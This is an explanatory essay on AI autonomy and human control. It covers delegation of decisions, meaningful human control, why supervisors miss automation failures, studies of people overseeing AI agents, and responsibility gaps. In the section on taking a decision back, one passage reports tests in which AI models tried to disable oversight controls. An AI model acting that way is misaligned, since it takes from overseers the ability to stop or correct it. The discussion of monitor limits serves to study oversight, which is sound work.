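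It is more useful to ask which decisions move from people to machines. Someone with a hammer controls every blow. As tools became more complex, people handed over basic operations and gained efficiency "at the expense of exhaustive control", as Fisher and colleagues put it. The owner of a self-driving car also hands over the job of obeying traffic rules. Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of a machine's autonomy from its scope, meaning the range of things it handles. Two robot vacuum cleaners might both run unattended, but one only finds its way round the furniture, while the other also picks a time that won't disturb the household. The second has taken over one more decision, and its owner probably cares more about when it makes noise than about which route it takes.

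The second step of the argument is weakest for tasks that no person ever performed. Suppose an online shop's software reprices 50,000 products every hour. No clerk ever did that, so the hourly prices are new decisions, not ones taken from a person. But a manager used to set the price of a kettle for the whole season, and that decision has moved to the software.

Spacecraft are a clearer exception. Bradshaw and colleagues explain that NASA designed Remote Agent, the software that ran Deep Space 1 in 1999, for missions where signals take too long for people on Earth to deal with urgent problems. If a fault needs a response within seconds and a signal takes minutes, no controller could have made the choice. Without such software, the spacecraft would have followed a fixed rule that engineers wrote years earlier, such as shutting down most of its equipment and waiting for instructions. The software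 replaces the choice those engineers made. For tasks like this, the argument that full autonomy moves decisions from people to machines holds only if decisions people made in advance count.

### Why the benefit and the loss have one source

A stronger version of the argument starts from why people build autonomous systems. These systems are useful where people can't specify each step beforehand or approve each one as it comes. If people could specify every step, an automated system would do the job and be easier to predict, and if they had time to approve every step, the machine would save them much less effort. Autonomy is therefore useful for the same reason that it reduces detailed control, which is that people don't have to settle the details.

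Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to handle complaints. For each one, the agent sends a refund, arranges another delivery or refuses the claim. It makes 600 decisions an hour. A person needs about a minute to review a decision properly, and so can review about 60 an hour. The company has three options.

The company can slow the agent to 60 decisions an hour and have the person approve each one. This keeps full control but cuts output by 90%. Nine more reviewers would restore the output, but all ten people could perhaps have handled the complaints themselves.

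An agent can run at full speed while a person reviews a random tenth of its decisions. If the agent makes 24,000 decisions in a 40-hour week and 1% are wrong, it makes 240 mistakes. The reviewer checks 2,400 decisions and finds about 24 mistakes, assuming they miss none. That is enough for a fair estimate of the error rate, but the other 216 or so mistakes go uncorrected.

The company can also decide by general rules. Suppose it tells the agent to refund every claim under £20 and to pass every claim over £200 to a person. If 300 claims an hour are under £20 and 50 are over £200, the reviewer can handle the large claims and still have time to check ten others. The rule for small claims leaves the agent nothing to choose, so the company has in effect made those 300 decisions in advance. The agent decides only the 250 in between, which might require judging whether a photo of a crushed box is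 convincing. If the company could write rules that settled those too, it wouldn't need an autonomous agent.

The company could also ask the reviewer to approve all 600 decisions at six seconds each. A person would then formally make every decision, but without the time or information to make it well. The company uses the machine because people lack that time and information, and *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* makes the same point about military operators.

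Faster reviewing may not help for long. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that people use any improvement to get more work out of a system. If better software let the reviewer check 120 decisions an hour, the company might raise the agent's workload to 1,200, and the reviewer would still check only a tenth of them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case. The leader of a research group has an AI agent that answers her messages, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, but occasionally checking overall patterns would be too coarse to ensure that she keeps her commitments, such as keeping some correspondence confidential.

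Baum and colleagues propose exercising most of the control before and after the agent acts. The group leader sets rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask her, then inspects what it did and revises the rules. Their proposal is based on Thomas Sheridan's list of a supervisor's five jobs: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Constant monitoring is the job that conflicts with the agent's autonomy, so the supervisor has to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

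This is harder than delegating to a human assistant, who picks up unwritten norms from colleagues and can say whether she understands why something matters. The group leader can't count on an AI agent to do either, so she has to write down commitments she may never have put into words.

The stronger version is right that people can't have the full benefit of autonomy and also settle every detail. The company gives up detailed control of all the decisions at once, but the reviewer can still pick out any complaint and overrule the agent on it.

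### Whether to stop short of full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude that people should not build such agents. They sort AI agents into five levels of autonomy. At the first four, developers control which code the agent can use. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the agent can write and run new code. They consider how the benefits and risks for each of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, change with the level.

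They find that the more control users cede, the greater the risks to people. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can make purchases for its owner but could also empty the account. Steps that look safe on their own can cause harm when combined. At lower levels of autonomy, developers can guard against security breaches by restricting the code, such as by blocking messages to outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may create breaches the developers did not foresee.

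This definition of full autonomy is unusual. A driverless taxi can complete a trip without human approval and without writing any code, so it can be fully autonomous in the ordinary sense but not in this one. But AI programming agents that write and run their own code are now in everyday use. If they count as fully autonomous, following the recommendation would mean restricting existing products as well as not developing new ones.

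Mitchell and colleagues rely more on reasoning about each value than on measurements of harm. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they list assistance, efficiency and relevance among the benefits that may increase with an agent's level of autonomy. They could reply that agents just below the top level would provide most of these benefits.

The risk of handing control to a machine also depends on who would otherwise have had it and how well they would have used it. Waymo's passengers hand over all of the driving, yet its cars are in injury crashes far less often than human drivers. Handing over more control therefore does not always increase risk.

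Mitchell and colleagues cite as a warning a 1980 false alarm in which US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about autonomy in general, because the computers raised the alarm but did not choose how to respond.

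Researchers have since mostly agreed that autonomy should have a limit, but they disagree about where. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one that is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. The complaints agent would not qualify, since the company sets its objective. At the third level, the choice of goal moves from people to the machine, and that choice matters far more than a decision about a refund. But because the definition includes a lack of oversight, the conclusion that such systems need oversight is partly built in.

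Adewumi and colleagues consider the counterargument that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They reply that people would then become redundant and lose their sense of value and their autonomy. This may be a good reason to accept slower progress, but it doesn't show that progress would be just as fast with people involved.

They also do not limit their position to current systems, because some of their arguments would still apply to better ones. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the milder view that deploying fully autonomous agents based on language models is premature.

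*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) looks for a middle position. Suppose an agent booking a trip must choose between a cheaper option and one that is more comfortable for a traveller with a bad back. If its objectives don't settle which matters more, the agent might have to adjust them. It could do so within limits, which requires much less autonomy than the freedom to set any goal. But the paper warns that the distinction may be subtle, that letting agents adjust their objectives may not be worth the risk, and that people may want to reserve some trade-offs between values for themselves.

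Deploying a fully autonomous system inevitably moves decisions from people to machines, but a company can choose a less autonomous system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capabilities. Its five levels give the user the role of operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and developers can build the same model and tools into an agent at any of them. Competition may make choosing less autonomy expensive, as it would for a company whose rivals process ten times as many complaints.

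### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the idea that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces this idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, which run along a single line from human control to computer control. Shneiderman uses two separate scales instead, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that good design can often achieve a high level of both. One example is a pump that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

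| Design | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | Low | Low |
| A machine picks the doses, using sensor readings and the time of day | High | Low |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | Low | High |
| The patient squeezes a trigger, and a machine works out a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease | High | High |

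The last design is probably the best of the four, and it gives the patient more control than a drip bag does. But compared with the third design, it moves the decision about dose size from the patient to the machine. Shneiderman can still rate the patient's control as high because the patient decides when to ask for relief and can get an explanation of the limits. Similarly, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the user chooses the picture and can tap to focus on something else.

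These examples refute the claim that people must lose control overall whenever a machine takes on more decisions. They don't refute the narrower claim that some decisions move from people to the machine. In each case the machine makes choices that a person could have made, but people keep control over the things they care about most.

Shneiderman accepts that some machines, such as airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene. Their makers have to rely on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds the example of high-speed trading programs, which could destabilize a market before traders can react, making the traders' authority over the programs meaningless.

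It is also hard to test how often high automation and high human control go together, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure either. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of both. In 2020 he rated self-driving cars as having high automation and inadequate human control, and hoped they would have high levels of both by 2040. He suggested that regional centres, like those for air traffic, could manage thousands of cars. A controller at such a centre who lowered the speed limit across a foggy district would have a lot of control, but would not decide when any particular car brakes.

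### New decisions for people

Bradshaw and colleagues object that the argument treats autonomy as a single quantity that passes from the person to the machine. They argue that automation changes people's work rather than just removing some of it. Someone with a household robot no longer does the chore but has to set the robot's goals, follow its progress and correct it. In the complaints example, the company used to decide individual claims and now decides where to set the £20 and £200 limits, how many decisions to sample, and when the error rate is high enough to stop the agent.

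People may therefore make as many decisions under automation as before, or more. But for the customer, the new decisions don't replace the old ones. A person used to consider a £90 claim and now no one does, however carefully the company's managers chose the limits.

They also deny that any system is fully autonomous, since none can perform competently in every task and situation. They quote the US Defense Science Board, which compared machines to soldiers, sailors and marines, who aren't fully autonomous either. This objection counts against claims that machines don't need people at all, but not against the three-step argument, which requires only a system that acts without approval in one stated task.

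### Whether decisions move to designers and commanders

Another objection is that the decisions move to other people, not to the machine. Mark Roorda's chapter in the NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre covers how NATO selects targets. According to the volume's preface, people answer the relevant legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage of that process, before anyone deploys a weapon. On this view, an autonomous weapon carries out decisions that commanders have already made.

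Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, contrast Roorda's position with that of other writers, including Peter Asaro, who insist that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. Suppose that at 9:00 a commander approves a weapon to attack radar vehicles in one valley during the next hour. At 9:40 it finds two and attacks one. The commander made what are probably the most important decisions, the kind of target, the place and the time, but the weapon chose which vehicle to hit. If an ambulance parked beside that vehicle at 9:35, the commander could not have taken it into account at 9:00. The best reason for requiring a later decision is that it can take such changes into account.

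Full autonomy moves some decisions from one group of people to another. Thousands of taxi drivers each decide how to treat a stopped school bus, whereas a few engineers set the policy for a whole driverless fleet. Those engineers have more power than any driver had, and people who worry about losing control may have good reason to worry about the engineers' power too.

But designers don't decide everything their machines do. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 because two features interacted badly. We could say that the engineers' decisions caused this behaviour, but nobody at Waymo appears to have chosen it. The more a system's behaviour surprises its designers, the less sense it makes to say that the decisions moved to them.

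### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to do more than press a button in response to a signal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into a theory that also covers civilian machines. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of responsibility, in which people control their actions if they act on a capacity to respond to reasons. Their theory extends this account to actions people carry out through machines and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

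The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently when the reason was different. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, control then depends less on who operates the machine than on how closely its behaviour follows people's reasons and goals. *CARE Drive* (2026) therefore applies the condition even to cars that nobody is directly operating.

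The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Suppose two customers report a missing parcel to the complaints agent in the same words, but one parcel contained a T-shirt and the other insulin. The company's managers would want the insulin replaced within hours. The agent tracks the managers' reason if it sends the new insulin by courier and the T-shirt with the next day's deliveries, but not if it treats both parcels alike.

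The tracing condition is met if the manager who introduced the agent knows that it can't read handwritten notes, has seen the kinds of mistake it makes, and accepts responsibility for how it treats customers. It isn't met if she was told only that the software "handles complaints" and the engineers who built it never knew that the company delivered medicine.

The agent could pass one test and fail the other. It might happen to treat insulin correctly although nobody in the company understands how it works, or the manager might understand it well and know that it ignores what is in the parcel. Having a person approve every decision in six seconds would not guarantee that either test is passed. The theory gives a good reason to reject the idea that people lose control whenever decisions move to a machine, since the agent can decide 250 claims an hour by itself and still be under meaningful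 human control.

However, the company may find it hard to show that its agent tracks the right reasons. It can send the agent pairs of test complaints that differ in one fact, as with the T-shirt and the insulin. But if ten yes-or-no facts could matter, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of complaint, and the company can test only for facts that somebody thought of. Partial predictability therefore limits this kind of control too, because people may have it without being able to show that they do.

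The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track when, for example, the customer wants a refund and the company wants to save money. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. In an example Baum and colleagues discuss, a self-driving car responds perfectly to every reason to brake or merge but ignores its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Likewise, the complaints agent might judge every photo correctly but answer so curtly that customers leave. Baum and colleagues want people to set out their distant reasons in advance because a machine that handles each step well may still miss them.

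### Taking a decision back

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls write that people who adopt AI willingly cede some of their decision-making power to it. But they argue that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to delegate, and should be able to reverse that choice. They call this "decide-to-delegate". Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and take full control.

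This is a good answer to the claim that delegation must mean a permanent loss of control, but it works less well if people don't know what they are delegating. Floridi and Cowls say that people need to know how the AI would act in their place when they choose who should decide. When a system is only partially predictable, people have only part of that knowledge.

Taking back the power to decide also doesn't undo decisions the machine has already made. If a manager notices after 20 minutes that the complaints agent is refusing valid claims, she can switch it off, but it will already have made 200 decisions. She can pay the claims it wrongly refused late, but if it had emailed customers' addresses to strangers, she couldn't undo the disclosure.

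Distance makes delegation harder to revoke. When Mars is 20 light-minutes away, controllers see a rover's mistake 20 minutes after it happens, and their order to stop takes another 20 minutes to arrive, so the rover acts by itself for at least 40 minutes. A missile with no radio link is an extreme case, because nobody can take back the choice of target after launch. It would be reasonable to demand much better evidence about such a missile than about a complaints agent, even if both choose equally well.

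Taking back a delegated decision also requires that the system not block the attempt. Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which AI models tried to disable oversight controls when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. A shutdown switch that the software can disable is a weaker safeguard than one that cuts the power.

Delegation can also become hard to reverse without anyone intending it. If the delivery company dismisses its complaints staff, it will need ten trained people to replace the agent at full speed, and after a few years it may have nobody left who knows how to judge a crushed box. Shneiderman lists this loss of skill among the unsolved problems. Floridi and Cowls ask that people be able to override any delegation "in principle", and the company would still meet that requirement. A stricter test would measure how long people would need to resume the work and how many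 decisions the machine would make in the meantime.

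## Can a human supervisor keep control of an autonomous system?

A human supervisor can usually keep control of an autonomous system if its failures are easy to notice and the supervisor has the time and skill to respond. For many supervisors, at least one of these conditions is missing. They can override the machine in principle, but in experiments they often don't, sometimes even when they are looking directly at the problem.

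In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make a supervisor's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks the designers don't know how to automate. Operators then have to handle the hardest cases without the routine work that used to maintain their skill and attention. They also have to check that the machine is working properly, although the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

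### Performance before and after a failure

Later experiments broadly support Bainbridge. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated how closely the systems' ranking by degree of automation matched their ranking on another measure. A correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no pattern.

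| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance when people took over after it failed | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |
| People's awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation improved results when the system worked normally but made them worse after a breakdown. The findings on workload and awareness were less consistent. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

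The harm after a failure was greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation there was −0.90, but only two experiments tested it. Most of the 18 experiments used students, who may not perform like a trained crew. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

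### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a more realistic test, in which 76 Volvo employees each supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front, on a test track at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead. The supervised car didn't brake or give a warning, and 21 drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it.

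Reminders, training and a requirement to hold the wheel did not prevent every crash. Every driver got a reminder after looking away for too long. Sixty had also been taught in training that the car couldn't detect objects on the road, and 30 of those had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 drivers crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off.

The reminders improved attention. In an earlier trial without them, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. But many of the drivers who crashed expected the car to avoid the obstacle, or realized too late that it wouldn't. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed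 the same drives and found that only drivers with high trust crashed.

The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some who crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they did nothing. They were also on a closed track with two researchers in the car, which may have made waiting seem safe. The crash rate could therefore be lower on a public road, but the experiment shows that a supervisor can watch the road, know the rules and still not act.

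### Why supervisors miss failures

Supervisors fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers looked away from the road much more.

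*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect people who are fully alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI by moving their own estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

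People may also check less to avoid work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Skills deteriorate without use. Bainbridge explains that an experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by controlling the process manually, which their successors would never have the chance to do.

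Supervisors may have too little time. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The Volvo drivers had three seconds after the obstacle came fully into view. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator began to respond to hazards significantly later when the car was steering itself than when they were driving.

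Even with plenty of time, a supervisor may have too little information. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, that judgement is also a poor test of the result, which is why Bainbridge calls the supervisor's task impossible.

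### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

People watch a machine less carefully after it has worked well for a long time, so making it more reliable can increase the number of failures that nobody catches. Here is an invented example with three versions of a partly automated car, each of which makes 10,000 trips:

| Version | Failures | Share the driver misses | Failures nobody catches |
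|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Fairly reliable | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Very reliable | 5 | 100% | 5 |

The second version fails a fifth as often as the first but causes more accidents, because its drivers have stopped expecting failures. The third is the safest, even though its drivers cannot supervise it effectively. A machine is therefore most dangerous when it works well enough for people to trust it but not well enough to run without supervision.

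A company can avoid this middle range by waiting until the machine is good enough to need no supervisor, or by splitting the task between the machine and a person. In a complaints department, for example, software could match each claim to an order, which it does more accurately than people, while a person judges the photo of the damaged box. The person then has their own work to do and doesn't need to monitor the software.

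Another possibility is to use a machine whose limits are so obvious that nobody relies on it. However, one visible failure may not be enough to make people careful. In one of the Volvo experiments, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

### Checking the work of AI agents

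People who supervise AI agents can usually take longer than three seconds, but they still miss errors that trigger no warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect.

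Participants readily identified the failures that the checks revealed, but they often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. In interviews before the experiment, participants said they checked an agent's work mainly when something went wrong. One recalled watching YouTube while an agent worked, and another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

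A detailed record of an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help its supervisor. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that uses a web browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

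The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, another 12 people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a clearer display can save time without improving control. A full list of steps is too long to read, but a summary can hide the step that went wrong.

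*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they need to supervise it while it runs. That may well be right, but it requires sustained attention, which people are particularly bad at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so it's unclear how closely these experiments match ordinary work.

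### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage records from millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

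Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt.

But many interruptions were not made to catch errors. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. And people who still use the product after 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start, so the figures may partly compare different kinds of people.

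Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models supervised them less on harder tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the records, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, so in most cases people could have corrected a mistake later if they had noticed it.

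Usage logs record whether someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. Users may be approving requests without thinking, but 93% would also be the right rate if 93% of requests were harmless. If seven out of 100 requests are harmful, a careful user who rejects those seven has the same approval rate as a careless user who rejects seven at random, but the careless user stops only about 0.5 harmful requests on average. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know which requests were harmful.

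The logs also can't show how many errors users missed or whether users interrupted in time, and they may omit checks made elsewhere, such as a colleague's review of the finished code. Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the experiments on attention give independent reasons to doubt that constant approval works.

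### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company's driverless cars contact a remote assistant when they meet a situation they can't handle on their own. The assistant therefore doesn't have to watch for trouble. This largely avoids the problem of fading attention, since each request is a reason to concentrate.

But the assistant has control only when the car requests help. A car that confidently mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin is unlikely to request help. The assistant also joins in the middle of a situation and may have only seconds to understand it. A wrong answer can be worse than none, as when an assistant told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus's signals weren't active.

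The number of cars that one person can serve depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. If each car requests help once every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, one person could in theory serve 240 cars, but only if the requests are evenly spaced. If all 240 requests came at once, the last car would wait two hours. A citywide event could cause such a surge. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

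Outsiders can't do this calculation for real fleets because the companies don't publish the figures. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and other companies about their remote staff. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, every company refused to disclose how often these workers intervene. Only Waymo used assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence.

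The inquiry also found that the delay between cars and remote staff varied widely and each company set its own limit for a safe delay. Delay matters most when the remote worker steers, because a car at 25 mph travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. It matters less when the car is stopped and waiting for advice. Markey has called for urgent federal regulation. The companies' refusal prevents anyone from checking how much of their safety record depends on people, though it doesn't show that their cars need frequent help.

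### Designs that help

Designers can make failures easier to notice. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, as a boiler weakens, a thermostat can keep the room at 20°C by running the boiler longer each day, until a cold night when it can't keep up. An alarm for unusually long running times would reveal the problem weeks earlier. For a programming agent, better automatic tests would turn some unnoticed defects into visible failures, which people are good at catching.

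An agent can also choose more carefully when to ask for human input. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The programmer Simon Willison considers it clearly unsafe to make people click "OK" every few steps. He prefers Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software screens the agent's actions, but notes that it would have failed to stop the action in 11% of the cases tested.

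Leaving people an important part of the decision may help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets for simulated pilots. The pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. This fits the finding that people do worst at taking over from automation when it chooses the action as well as analysing the information.

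Practice can preserve operators' skills. Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't feasible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so training should cover general strategies as well as specific responses. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that airlines teach pilots how automation can fail and encourage them to fly manually on occasion. Supervisors of machines that seldom need help may require the most training, because they get the least experience at work.

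When a failure leaves no time for a person to respond, the machine has to make itself safe. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge says the plant shouldn't be built. Victor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cars: either the automation shouldn't depend on the driver, or the driver must clearly understand that it only assists. However, stopping isn't always safe, as the cars that stalled in San Francisco showed.

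### When adding a person makes results worse

A supervisor can introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Bainbridge describes an earlier study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made all the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work.

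*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes medical trials with mixed results. In one, giving doctors access to the AI model GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors who used AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone. Such a result gives little support to the assumption that a person and a machine together must do better than either alone, though it doesn't prove that the doctors added nothing.

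Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on how good the machine already is. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if

$$e \times c > (1 - e) \times f$$

A human reviewer who corrects 60% of a machine's wrong decisions and spoils 3% of its right ones reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer corrects 12 decisions in every 100 and spoils about 2. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects about 1 and spoils about 3, which raises the error rate from 2% to 3.7%.

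The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they seldom are. A reviewer who delays three valid refunds by a day but stops an agent from emailing customers' addresses to strangers is probably still worth having.

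## Who is responsible for a decision nobody foresaw, and what does the law require?

When an autonomous system causes harm that its supervisor couldn't have prevented, people still want to hold somebody responsible. The engineers, the company and the supervisor can each say that they didn't choose the harmful action and couldn't have known it would happen. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed in such cases, and call this a *responsibility gap*. The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because people can often foresee the kind of harm a machine will do even if they can't foresee the particular incident. The law can also make a company pay without proof that anyone was at fault.

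### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. If a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.
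3. Nobody therefore has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does.

A delivery robot might learn that it saves time by keeping close to the shopfronts, and then knock over a woman stepping out of a bakery. No engineer wrote a rule about shopfronts, and the depot's staff noticed only that deliveries were getting faster. Matthias thought society would either have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

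Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be guilty of a war crime. But the programmers may have warned the army about the machine's limits, and the commander who sent it out didn't choose its target. The machine did choose, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently without being fully responsible. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

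### Foreseeing the harm but not the occasion

Both arguments depend on what people must foresee to be responsible. If they must foresee the particular act, the gap is large, since partial predictability means they usually can't. If they only need to foresee that the machine will sometimes cause this kind of harm, the gap is much smaller.

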